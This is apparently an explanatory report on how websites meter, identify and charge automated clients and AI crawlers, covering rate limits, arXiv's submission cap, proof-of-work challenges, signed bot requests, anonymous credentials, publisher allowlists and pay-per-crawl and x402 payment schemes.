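| NCBI, no key | 3 a second | Those from one IP address | 10,800 |
| NCBI, with key | 10 a second | Those using one key | 36,000 |
| GitHub, not logged in | 60 an hour | Those from one IP address | 60 |
| GitHub, logged in | 5,000 an hour | One user's | 5,000 |
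| arXiv | 1 every 3 seconds | One user's, from all machines | 1,200 |

NCBI and GitHub allow more requests from clients that identify themselves. GitHub gives logged-in users more than 80 times as many requests as anonymous ones. EDGAR's limit covers all of a user's machines combined, but the Commission cannot easily tell which machines belong together, so it also asks clients to include a name and contact address in the user-agent header.

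GitHub comes closest to measuring how much work a request takes. Besides its hourly limit, it has a limit in points, and reading usually uses one point while making a change uses five. NCBI asks people to run large jobs at weekends or overnight on the US East Coast. Its rule is the only one of these that takes into account how busy the service is likely to be with other users' requests.

Rate limits can block even light users. In May 2026, Anthony told arXiv that every request from one IP address was getting a 429 error, including a search for a single paper (*API access blocked*, 2026). The requests came from a small personal reading tool, and Anthony had since added a five-second delay and corrected a faulty query. arXiv replied that its rate limits were temporary and expired automatically.

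In *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*, Maltzan (2026) put off any increase in arXiv's API limits because use was very high, and expected arXiv to introduce API keys later. In June, Maltzan (2026) reported in *Rate limit issue* that the API had been slow for several days and had sent 429 errors too quickly during a surge of traffic. arXiv then limited the new traffic. The published limit of one request every three seconds had not changed, but arXiv could refuse a client's requests because of other clients' traffic.

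### Two papers a month

arXiv has also put a quota on the papers it receives. Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit two new papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time. The scarce resource is the time of the volunteer moderators who check submissions. As Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains, there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators restrained only people well above it. This was a latent constraint of the kind Surden described, and AI tools have weakened it. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it works out better rules and tools.

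In October, the first month of the cap, submissions rose by another 4% to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap limits only how many papers each person submits, so the total can still grow. Someone who used to submit one paper a month can increase to two, and each new submitter gets their own allowance. If each person submitted two papers, 21,076 people could reach October's total.

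The cap may have worked even though the total rose. The total might have grown more without it, and October is often busier than September. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Limiting those authors could help moderators considerably while barely changing the monthly total.

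The cap may also be easy to get around because it counts only the person who submits a paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. arXiv could prevent this by counting every author, but then a student might be unable to post a paper because a prolific co-author had already reached the cap.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv based the cap on how much time its volunteers have instead of how much science people are doing, and that rejected submissions count towards it. Counting rejected submissions makes sense for protecting moderators, who have to check those too. But the cap applies regardless of quality, so a researcher with three good papers has to hold one back even though someone else can submit two weak ones.

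### Making each visitor do some work

Counting also fails when a crawler spreads its requests over so many addresses that each sends only a few. Some sites respond with a proof-of-work challenge, a puzzle that the visitor's computer must solve before the server sends the page. The best-known program for this is Anubis, which the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025 after a crawler overloaded Iaso's code server.

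Anubis sends the browser a string of characters. The browser adds a number to the string and calculates a hash, a fixed-length code that changes unpredictably whenever the input changes. It tries one number after another until the hash begins with enough zeros. Each digit of the hash has 16 possible values, so finding one that begins with four zeros takes an average of 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts. The server can check the answer with a single calculation. It then gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with later requests to show that it has solved the puzzle.

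A crawler that keeps its cookie can fetch many pages after solving one puzzle, but one that poses as a new visitor for every page has to solve a new puzzle each time. The extra work therefore falls on crawlers that evade request counting.

However, each puzzle takes little computation. A computer that makes a million attempts a second solves one in about 0.07 seconds and 100,000 in under two hours. An old phone that manages 50,000 attempts a second needs 1.3 seconds for one. If the owner requires a fifth zero, the work grows sixteenfold, to about one second on the computer and 21 seconds on the phone. Making the puzzles harder would therefore drive away people with old phones long before it deterred a company with a data centre.

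The usual puzzle also requires JavaScript, which some people turn off and many useful programs cannot run. Anubis probably works best against crawlers whose operators haven't adapted to it. In August 2025, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that AI crawlers had begun solving its Anubis challenges.

### Announcing quotas in advance

With response headers, an agent learns a site's limit only after it has made a request. In June 2026, Bandara and colleagues proposed a file named agents.txt in which a site would publish its limits for different kinds of agents. A shortened version of their example reads:

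```
[personal-agent]
allow: true
rate-limit: 100000 tokens/day

[training-crawler]
allow: conditional
license-required: true
```

These tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process, and are unrelated to the token bucket. If a page contains 2,000 of them, a personal agent can read 50 pages a day. The agent would state its purpose in a request header, such as `Agent-Intent: personal-use`, and the server would apply the matching rules. The agent could plan its work before opening the first page, or choose another site if the quota was too small.

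Bandara and colleagues argue that agents.txt, unlike robots.txt, would not be an honour system, because the server would enforce its rules. The server can enforce the daily limit, but it has to rely on the agent's stated purpose to choose which limit applies, so a training crawler could claim to be a personal agent. The proposal includes cryptographic signatures to make impersonation harder. These can show which operator sent a request, but not what the operator will do with the page.

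Text tokens are also a poor measure of server load, because a search that returns three lines can take more work than sending a long article from a cache. And a daily limit allows an agent to read all 50 pages in a few seconds. An owner who mainly wants to keep a server running would need to add a limit on requests per second to the file.

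## Proving who is asking: signed requests from bots

A rate limit works only if the server can recognise the client it is counting, and a crawler can get a fresh allowance by changing its name or address. Supporters of signed requests therefore want bot operators to sign their requests with a cryptographic key, so that nobody else can use an operator's name.

Honest operators would gain from this too. Nottingham (2025) describes how a site receiving abusive traffic could keep serving bots that have proved their identity and behave well, and block any others that request more than a browser conceivably could. Blocking an IP address also shuts out other people who use it, including whoever gets it next, while blocking a signed identity affects only one bot. The site could also tell the bot why it refused the request.

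### Why names and addresses fail

Anyone can write "GPTBot" in the user-agent header. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) also point out that a browsing agent built on Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome, may have to put the browser's name in that header for pages to display properly, which leaves no good place for the agent's own name.

Many operators also publish lists of the IP addresses their bots use. The addresses are harder to fake, but the lists can be confusing. A cloud company may list an address and rent it to an operator that also lists it, and little connects the operator's list to whoever is actually using the address. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and slow, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

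An operator could instead agree on a password with each website. That is practical for a few partners but not for a crawler that visits millions of sites, and changing a leaked password would mean contacting all of them.

### Inside a signed request

Web Bot Auth is the name of an IETF working group and of the signing scheme it is developing. The current version is a September 2026 draft by Meunier (Cloudflare) and Major (Google).

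An operator creates a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. It signs requests with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature but not to make one. The operator publishes its public keys in a key directory, a file at a fixed path on its website. For an invented travel service called TripBot, the address would be `https://tripbot.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.

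TripBot's agent might then send this request to the hotel guide. The values are invented, the two long codes are shortened, and `Signature-Input` would normally be a single line:

```
GET /hotels/lisbon HTTP/1.1
Host: hotelguide.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://tripbot.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796126400;expires=1796126460;
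    keyid="tR4b...9xQ";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mK7c...Zw==:
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the website where the server can find TripBot's keys. `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that TripBot signed, when the signature begins and expires (in seconds since 1970), and a hash identifying the key it used. `Signature` contains the signature itself.

To produce the signature, TripBot's software writes out the listed parts in order:

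```
"@method": GET
"@authority": hotelguide.example
"@path": /hotels/lisbon
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://tripbot.example"
```

The bot adds the times, the key identifier and the tag to the text, then signs the whole text with the private key. If anyone changes one of these parts on the way, the signature no longer matches.

The server checks the request as follows:

1. It reads the three signature headers. If it cannot parse them, it may reply with status 400, which means a malformed request.
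2. It looks for TripBot's keys in its cache. If they aren't there, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection.
3. It picks the key whose identifier matches `keyid`.
4. It writes out the same text from the request it received, and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits.
5. It checks that the signature has not expired.

The request may be verified, invalid or unverified. "Unverified" means the server could not determine whether the request was valid, perhaps because TripBot's website was down. Meunier and Major advise site owners not to treat such a request as either genuine or forged. A site can also leave the whole check to its CDN.

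The server has to record which website each key came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at attacker.example and sends a request that correctly names that site, so the server stores the key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but names tripbot.example in the header. A server that looked up keys by identifier alone would find the key, accept the signature and attribute the request to TripBot. TripBot could not prevent this, because the server would never have checked TripBot's directory.

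Jonathan Hoyland pointed out at the group's November 2025 meeting that anyone can copy another operator's public key and publish it on their own website, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Meunier and Major now recommend that a directory sign its own contents with each key it lists, which shows that whoever assembled it holds the private keys.

### Copied requests and stolen keys

Someone who sees a signed request, such as a company that relays traffic, can copy it and send it again. This is called a replay, and the signature will still be valid until it expires. TripBot's signature lasts 60 seconds. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours.

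How a copied request can be used depends on which parts the operator signed. The draft requires only the site's name (or the page's full address) and the `Signature-Agent` entry. If TripBot had signed only the site's name and that entry, a copy would work for every page on the hotel guide. Because TripBot also signed the method and path, a copy can only request the Lisbon page again. No standard part covers the body of a request, such as the contents of a booking form, so an agent that submits forms would have to add a hash of the body and sign that too.

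A server can catch replays by asking for a nonce, a value used in only one request. It then has to record the nonces it has seen and share that record among all the machines that serve the site.

If someone steals TripBot's private key, TripBot can delete the matching public key from its directory, but it has no way to alert the servers that have stored a copy. A server that keeps its copy for a day may accept the thief's requests for up to a day after the deletion.

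### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the request had the private key matching the public key published at the address given. Meunier and Major write that the signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". A site can usually infer the operator when the address belongs to a well-known company, but if the domain is newly registered, the site learns little beyond the domain name.

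A signature on a request doesn't show what the operator will do with the page, whether its bot behaves well or which person sent an agent. Meunier and Major advise against using keys that belong to individuals, because websites could use them to track people. The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* group excludes authenticating end users, defining a vocabulary for bots' purposes and keeping track of their reputations.

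The signature may also belong to a company that runs software for others. Cloudflare's own platform runs programs for thousands of operators, from large firms to unknown developers. Lee and Becker propose in *Your site, your rules* that such platforms name the actual operator in the existing `Forwarded` header. A site would then have to trust the platform to fill it in correctly.

Signing is voluntary, so a fetcher that imitates a browser, as xAI's did, can keep sending unsigned requests. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is a bot or has something to hide, since most requests are unsigned.

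An operator can also abandon one domain and start signing from another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the scheme for honest clients whose operators want sites to recognise them. So if the hotel guide gives every signed client 1,000 pages a day, a crawler with ten domains still gets 10,000. Signatures can therefore support a limit only at sites that treat unfamiliar clients worse than familiar ones. If the guide gave unfamiliar clients ten pages a day and familiar ones 1,000, a crawler would need 100 new domains to match one established domain, and operators would have a reason to protect their domains' reputations.

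### A late standard

The IETF approved the group's charter on 23 October 2025, with deadlines for three documents. Two specifications were due at the IESG, the committee that approves IETF standards, by the end of April 2026: one for authenticating bots and another for providing more information about them. A guide to running the system was due by the end of August. In early September, the IETF's page for the group still listed no document for any of the three deadlines. Meunier and Major's draft became an official working-group document only on 1 September, four months after it should have been finished.

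Disagreement about the scheme's purpose caused part of the delay. At the November 2025 meeting, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the documents and asked the group to define the problem first. Campbell also suggested a less demanding existing method, in which both sides prove their identity while setting up the encrypted connection. Nottingham's *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* set out possible uses, but it was last revised in April 2026 and expired in October.

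The second specification, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), proposes a file in which an operator describes its bot, including its purpose and expected request rate. A site could compare that rate with what its server can handle before the bot starts sending many requests, although the information would be self-reported.

Some operators already sign their bots' requests, before the standard is finished. Meunier and Major let servers accept an older form of the `Signature-Agent` header because some bots still send it. Cloudflare runs a public demonstration server and presents signatures as the method for crawlers that want to identify themselves without being impersonated. Some payment schemes for crawlers and agents also rely on signatures.

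### Blocked unless listed

While the standard was delayed, large sites and CDNs were already changing how they treat unfamiliar bots. CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) reported that Cloudflare began requiring site owners to opt in to AI crawlers in July 2025. A year later, Cloudflare replaced that rule with a more detailed one. For domains that joined on or after 15 September 2026, it allows search crawlers by default but blocks training crawlers and agents, including user-triggered fetchers such as ChatGPT-User, on pages with advertisements (Cloudflare, 2026). Site owners can change these defaults.

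Lee and Becker say the focus is on advertisements because an owner who puts an ad on a page expects a person to see it, and a bot that reads the page for someone may keep that person away. From the same date, customers who block training were also due to block crawlers that combine training with search, including Googlebot, unless they opted out.

Cloudflare also keeps a list of Verified bots. To join it, an operator has to represent its bot honestly and not abuse its access. Cloudflare blocks unlisted bots by default, while Verified bots can enter if the site allows their category. Lee and Becker call the threat of losing trusted status with Cloudflare "a deterrent with teeth". More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare.

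Several news publishers have made similar lists. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, began disallowing all bots by default in May 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026). The *Journal*'s robots.txt makes exceptions for more than 60 bots, including three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company. Only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites disallow all bots by default. Blocking particular AI crawlers is much more common. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 79% of almost 100 top British and American news sites block at least one training crawler.

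Reuters and Time switched to allowlists (lists of the bots a site admits) at about the same time as Dow Jones. In Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, Reuters managers say a bot has to offer a fair exchange by paying for a licence, bringing readers, helping the site function or supporting its advertising. They expect some bots to ignore robots.txt but hope the list will push AI companies to negotiate. Alphonse Hardel of Reuters says serving fewer bots has saved almost enough to pay for the blocking service.

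The magazine publisher People Inc. uses technical blocks instead of relying on robots.txt. When it switched from a list of banned bots to a list of permitted ones, the number of user-agent names it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000. The switch also broke all its email syndication for about five minutes, because People Inc. had forgotten to permit its partners' systems, which check links before publishing. A company can quickly notice and repair a mistake that stops its own business, but it is less likely to notice that it has shut out a researcher.

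### The gatekeeper objection

Critics worry that once sites can reliably identify bots, they will admit only a few well-known ones, and that whoever keeps the lists will control access to the web. The group's founders anticipated this concern, and an early *DRAFT Charter* ruled out any new "choke points" around the identity of clients other than browsers. Under the milder approved charter, the group should take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and should address the effects on the openness of the web.

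Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, state the objection most specifically. A site that can identify each bot can single out those that serve the public but inconvenience the site. A government might block a bot that tracks police activity. An employer or a housing site might block one that looks for discrimination, and a shop might block one that compares prices. Rescorla and Barnes also fear that people would no longer be able to collect web pages anonymously with automated tools.

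The people who run these bots have good reasons to hide the bots' names. A shop that recognises an auditor's bot can block it or show it better prices than everyone else sees. Noble's defence of automated access, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, applies more strongly to signed requests than to preference signals, because a researcher can ignore a line in robots.txt but not a CDN that refuses the connection.

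Archives have the opposite problem, because they identify themselves openly and sites can refuse them by name. By May 2026, more than 340 local news outlets were limiting the Internet Archive's access to their journalism, according to an earlier Nieman Lab article that Deck links to. The title of Euronews' *Why news publishers are blocking AI from accessing internet archives* (2026) indicates that publishers were trying to stop AI companies from getting their articles through archives. The crawlers in Tobitt's count include CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit whose free copies of the web serve academic researchers as well as AI companies. Neither organisation would do well under Reuters's test, since an archive doesn't buy licences and sends publishers few readers.

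Small newcomers may fare no better. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchants' websites with two bots that openly gave their name and operator. Neither bot could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%). The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for shops and 43% for the 35 travel sites. The bots did not sign their requests. Signatures might have helped at some sites, but they would have proved only that the bots came from a company most of these merchants had never heard of.

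### Keys without a registry

Supporters of Web Bot Auth can reply that nobody needs permission to use it. An operator publishes its own keys on its own domain, and Meunier and Major designed the system to need no prior arrangement between a bot and a site. A student with a cheap domain can sign requests just as Google can. The charter names web archivers and link checkers among the intended users, and a small archive that signs its requests could at least show that they don't come from a scraper using its name.

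This answers the worry about a central registry of keys, but not the one about lists of approved bots. The student can prove that a request came from her domain, but the site can still reject it because the domain isn't on Cloudflare's list or Reuters's. Lee and Becker say Cloudflare is making it easier to become Verified. They also concede that their system may not work beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and suggest private rate limits for the others.

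### A limit without a name

A site operator who only wants to prevent overload needs proof that a visitor has not used up an allowance, but doesn't need to know who the visitor is. Anonymous credentials can provide that proof. The simplest kind works like a book of tickets, and the IETF has standardised it as Privacy Pass. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how it could apply to agents.

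A person logs in to an AI company's service, which allows that person's agent, say, 100 tickets an hour. For each ticket, the agent makes up a random serial number and disguises it, and the issuer signs the disguised number without being able to read the original. This is like stamping a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the stamp marks the slip inside. The agent removes the disguise and gives the website one ticket with each request. The website checks the signature and confirms that the serial number is new to it. Even if the issuer and the website compare records, they cannot tell whose ticket it was.

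Tickets take little work to check, but issuing each one adds about half a kilobyte of traffic. A site also can't cancel the remaining tickets of a visitor who turns out to be an attacker, because it can't identify which tickets belong to that visitor.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), a newer scheme that the IETF's Privacy Pass group has been considering, work more like a prepaid card. Suppose the hotel guide allows each visitor's agent 50 pages a day:

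1. **Issue.** The agent receives a credential with a balance of 50 and a hidden serial number.
2. **Spend.** To open a page, the agent reveals the serial number and proves that its balance is large enough, without revealing the balance.
3. **Change.** The server checks that the serial number is new. It delivers the page and issues a replacement credential with a balance of 49 and another hidden serial number.
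4. **Exhaustion.** After 50 pages the balance is zero. The agent can no longer produce the proof, so the server refuses its requests until it can get a new credential the next day.

The proof in the second step is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The balance has to stay hidden because balances of 37 and then 36 could be used to link two requests that probably came from the same agent. The server's operator could also give one visitor an unusual balance to recognise them later.

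The server can vary how much it deducts per request. It could deduct one credit for a cached article and ten for a search that puts a heavy load on the database, which would track the real load more closely than counting requests. If the server is confident that a request is part of an attack, it can withhold the replacement credential, so the client can't continue using the credits.

With a single ACT credential, an agent has to wait for each replacement before making its next request, so it can't open 20 pages at once. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), another proposal, allow simultaneous requests up to a fixed number. The agent can make that many requests at each site that accepts the credential, and the sites cannot link its visits. But a site cannot revoke an ARC credential on its own.

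In Cloudflare's tests, the server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue one ARC credential for 1,000 requests, compared with 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 single tickets of the faster type. Checking each request took about 0.7 milliseconds with ARC and 1.8 with ACT, compared with less than 0.1 with a ticket. At 1.8 milliseconds each, a server could check about 560 requests a second one after another. That is plenty for a site that delivers 100 pages a second, but the checks would be a considerable load for a CDN.

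A more serious drawback is that checking an ACT or ARC credential requires the issuer's private key. If Cloudflare issues the credential, only sites behind Cloudflare can accept it, which gives the CDN back much of the power critics wanted to take away. Versions that anyone could check are possible but less efficient.

### Who hands out the credentials?

Somebody has to stop one visitor from collecting a thousand credentials. Apple has done this since 2022 with Private Access Tokens, which use the device as evidence. Mozilla (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser, credits them with protecting privacy and showing that rate limits help websites. But they work only if the manufacturer controls the device, so Mozilla objects that wide use would let hardware companies decide which software people may use on the web. Cloudflare proposed a test for such systems in April 2026, which sysdesign-wiki's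 *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) quotes. Cloudflare wrote that "we should stop" unless people anywhere can build their own device or browser and still reach the web.

Rescorla and Barnes propose spreading the task among several independent organisations, which they call anchors. An anchor might check that an operator is a registered company or owns a domain, or might just charge $100, before giving it an endorsement. The operator then proves to a website that it has an endorsement from that anchor, without revealing which endorsement, and receives a credential with a usage limit. The website accepts each endorsement only once in a given period, so the operator can't use the same one to get more credentials during that time.

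A shop could then limit every bot an anchor has approved, but it could not pick out the one that compares prices. It could no longer ban a single bot by name or audit what a particular bot has done. Rescorla and Barnes accept these losses in exchange for anonymity. The working group scheduled 40 minutes each for their proposal and for signatures at its July 2026 meeting, according to the agenda (IETF, 2026). The proposal is at an early stage, and its security has had little analysis.

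Websites would still choose which anchors to trust, and a large CDN could become one. If all the big sites accepted only that anchor, the CDN would be a gatekeeper again. It would still have to set up a separate system for a customer before it could favour one approved bot over another on that customer's site.

Rescorla and Barnes also warn that a bot can obtain several credentials if registration is cheap and the checks are lax. Suppose an anchor charges $100 and a website allows each endorsed client 1,000 pages a day. A company that wants a million pages a day needs 1,000 registrations, at a one-time cost of $100,000, which a large AI developer could easily afford. A student who wants to save a few hundred pages before a local newspaper closes would have to pay $100.

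## Charging for access: pay-per-crawl and payment protocols

A rate limit applies equally to pages that a client's operator badly needs and pages the operator collects out of habit. Supporters of pay-per-crawl, in which an automated client pays for each page it fetches, want the operator to decide which pages are worth fetching. An operator who has to pay will fetch only the pages that are worth more than the price.

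Supporters also think charging AI crawlers is fairer to websites than the usual choices of blocking them or admitting them for free. Blocking earns a site nothing, and with free access the site has to pay for serving the crawlers, often without getting readers in return. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) presents charging as a "third path" that publishers had asked for in hundreds of conversations.

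A price could replace some of the effort that used to limit human visitors. At one cent a page, an agent that opened forty pages to find a hotel would cost its user forty cents, so its developer would have a reason to make it open fewer pages. Crawler operators could save much more by skipping pages that haven't changed since their last visit. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, writes that such pages seem to account for more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots.

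### Payments too small for a card

Status 402, "Payment Required", has been part of the web's basic protocol since the 1990s, but sites hardly used it, partly because small sums were expensive to collect. According to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), the payment company Stripe normally charges American online sellers 2.9% of each card payment plus 30 cents. On a one-cent page, the fee would be about thirty times the price. If a client paid for 1,000 pages at once, the fee would be 59 cents on a $10 bill.

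Another obstacle was that people found it tiring to decide whether each article was worth a few cents, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. An agent can decide by following a rule its user sets once, such as a budget of 50 cents for the whole search.

Pay-per-crawl avoids a fee on each small charge by combining many charges into one bill. The payment protocol x402 keeps the payments separate but transfers the money more cheaply.

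### Pay-per-crawl, request by request

Cloudflare has been testing pay-per-crawl with selected customers since July 2025. For each AI crawler, the site owner chooses whether to allow it, block it or charge it. Suppose the hotel guide charges one cent a page, and TripBot requests a page without offering to pay. Cloudflare answers for the guide:

```
HTTP/1.1 402 Payment Required
crawler-price: USD 0.01
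```

TripBot can accept by repeating the request with the same price:

```
GET /hotels/lisbon HTTP/1.1
Host: hotelguide.example
crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01
```

Cloudflare then delivers the page and confirms the charge:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
crawler-charged: USD 0.01
```

TripBot needed two requests to buy one page, but it could have used one by including `crawler-max-price: USD 0.05` in the first. Cloudflare would still have charged one cent, because the crawler pays the owner's price, not its maximum. If the guide's price had been ten cents, TripBot would have received a 402 response instead of the page.

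The example leaves out the signature headers, which every paying crawler has to send so that nobody else can run up a bill in its name. Since December 2025, the crawler has also had to sign its price offer, according to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025). Otherwise, a company relaying the request could change the offer.

A site owner can set a crawler to "charge" even if the crawler has no Cloudflare billing account and so cannot pay. The crawler then gets an HTTP 402 response instead of the page. This works like an ordinary block, except that the crawler's operator learns that access may be for sale.

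Cloudflare's *AI Crawl Control* charges a crawler each time it fetches a page, including repeat fetches, but not for failed requests. Some files, including robots.txt, are always free, so a crawler can read a site's rules before paying. Cloudflare does not cap an operator's spending, so an operator whose faulty crawler fetched a million pages at one cent each would owe $10,000.

Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the operator through Stripe and pays the site owner monthly. It is the merchant of record, the company that formally makes the sale. Owners could not see their balance in Cloudflare's control panel and had to ask for it, according to Cloudflare's billing instructions.

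At first, each site had a single price. Since June 2026, according to Cloudflare's change log, the owner's server has been able to set a price for each page or request. The hotel guide could therefore charge more for a search that puts a heavy load on its database than for an article the CDN has already stored.

### x402: paying inside the request

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced the payment protocol x402 in May 2025. Clients usually pay with a stablecoin, a digital token designed to match the value of an ordinary currency. The most common one is USDC, which is worth one dollar. A blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers, records each payment.

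Cloudflare's *x402* guide describes the exchange, which would work like this if the hotel guide used it:

1. TripBot requests a page. The server replies with a 402 and a `PAYMENT-REQUIRED` header, which contains the price, the token, the blockchain to use and the address that should receive the money.
2. TripBot's wallet, the software that holds its payment keys, signs an authorisation to transfer 0.01 USDC to that address. TripBot repeats the request with the authorisation in a `PAYMENT-SIGNATURE` header.
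3. The server checks that the authorisation is valid. It can leave this to a facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain for it.
4. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, and the money moves from TripBot's wallet to the guide's. This is called settlement.
5. The server sends the page with a `PAYMENT-RESPONSE` header confirming the payment.

The facilitator never holds the money. In the version that Coinbase documents, the server checks the authorisation, then does the work before settlement. If settlement fails, the server can withhold the result, but it has already done the work. The wasted work hardly matters for a stored page, though it could for a long computation. Sellers can set a maximum and charge only for what the client used, or settle many payments together.

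The main difference from pay-per-crawl is that TripBot needs no account with the seller or with Cloudflare. It can buy one page from a site it will never visit again, and the seller doesn't have to know who runs TripBot. This would partly help a researcher who wants to stay anonymous, but anyone can look up which wallet paid which address, so someone who linked the wallet to the researcher could see all its purchases.

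Instant payment is less convenient for operators that buy millions of pages, because they want time to dispute a charge and a single total for their accounts. Cloudflare has therefore proposed a version of x402 with delayed settlement.

Anonymous payments make it hard for sellers to handle taxes. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and AWS Embed x402 Agent Payments at the Edge* (2026) quotes a business owner who asks whom to invoice for 10,000 anonymous payments and how much value-added tax to apply. The tax can depend on the buyer's country, which a wallet address doesn't reveal. InfoQ found that neither Cloudflare nor Amazon had addressed this. Pay-per-crawl avoids this problem because Cloudflare knows both parties.

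### Amazon and Cloudflare in 2026

In June 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) added x402 payments to its content delivery network. Site owners can set different prices based on a bot's identity and purpose, for example charging a verified search crawler one price and an unverified agent another (AWS, 2026). AWS does not charge extra for the feature. Owners receive payment in stablecoins, and AWS planned to add ordinary payments through Stripe.

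About two weeks later, Cloudflare opened a waiting list for a similar product. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, Ridgely and Papper) describes a system for charging any visitor for any resource, such as a cent for each request to a database. Pay-per-crawl, by contrast, is only for AI crawlers registered with Cloudflare.

With both products, the CDN checks the payment, so unpaid requests never reach the origin server and the site gets some protection from overload even if nobody pays. Both depended on Coinbase's facilitator when they were announced, although x402 allows other facilitators. In April, Coinbase had handed the protocol to a foundation whose members include AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic.

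### Prices in a text file

A client that gets a 402 response sees the price only after requesting the page, while a licence file publishes the terms in advance. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of publishers and web companies launched in September 2025, adds a line to robots.txt that points to a separate file of licence terms. The terms can allow free use, require credit to the source, or set a price for each crawl or each AI answer that draws on the page. RSL doesn't stop a crawler that ignores the file unless the site's server or CDN also checks for a licence.

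Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, combines a price list with a way to enforce it. Chowdhury objects that systems able to charge crawlers require a site to route its traffic through a particular company, and designed terms.txt to run on the owner's own server. The hotel guide's file might include these lines:

```
Path: /guides/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: search allow
Purpose: train-ai charge 0.002 USD/request

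Path: /reviews/
Unsigned: challenge
Purpose: agent charge 0.01 USD/request
Purpose: train-ai deny
```

A client signs its request together with its stated purpose and, if the page costs money, attaches a payment voucher it obtained beforehand. The server checks the request against the file, then returns the page with a signed receipt that records the client's operator, the purpose, the path and the time. The server adds each receipt to a log in which every entry depends on the one before, so nobody can later delete one without detection. If the guide and TripBot disagreed about a bill, they could compare receipts.

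In Chowdhury's tests, the checks added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds per request, which is acceptable for most sites. But as with agents.txt, the server cannot verify a client's stated purpose, so Chowdhury relies on later audits to catch false statements.

In the sample file, `Unsigned: allow` keeps the guides open to ordinary browsers, which don't sign their requests. But it also lets a training crawler leave out its signature and read them for free instead of paying $0.002 a page. The owner could require signatures, as for the reviews, but that would also shut out people using ordinary browsers. Chowdhury accepts that terms.txt cannot stop unsigned scraping and suggests requiring signatures only where pages are costly to serve.

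### Paying for use instead of fetches

An AI company may crawl a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it. Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value" for this reason. In July 2026, a year after launching pay-per-crawl, Cloudflare began turning it into "Pay Per Use". In one experiment, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their pages appear in its results. In another, agents using You.com buy individual pieces of premium content as they need them.

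Payment by use may be fairer to authors, but it does less to limit traffic. If Ceramic.ai's crawler fetched a page a hundred times and the page never appeared in a result, the publisher would have served a hundred requests without being paid.

*Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes a guide from the advertising-software organisation Prebid, which divides the market into four models: pay per access, pay per use, revenue share and direct deals. Microsoft runs a marketplace where publishers set the terms on which they offer content to AI companies, and Google is testing its own payments. *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare And Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) reports that the Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft schemes differ in how they pay, how much control they give content owners and what they report to them.

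| Arrangement | Who pays | For what | Who can check the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-per-crawl | The crawler's operator, through Cloudflare | Each page delivered | The operator and the site owner, from their logs |
| x402 | Whoever funds the client's wallet | Each request | Both sides; payments are also public |
| Pay per use | The AI company | Each permitted use, such as a search result | The AI company; the publisher relies on its reports |
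| Microsoft's marketplace | The AI company using the content | Use in AI answers | Publishers rely on Microsoft's usage reports |
| Revenue share | The AI company, from its income | The publisher's contribution, as the company measures it | The AI company |
| Google's pilot | Google | A monthly sum | Google, which shows publishers no calculation |
| Direct deal | The AI company | Whatever the contract covers | Depends on the contract; a fixed fee needs no count |

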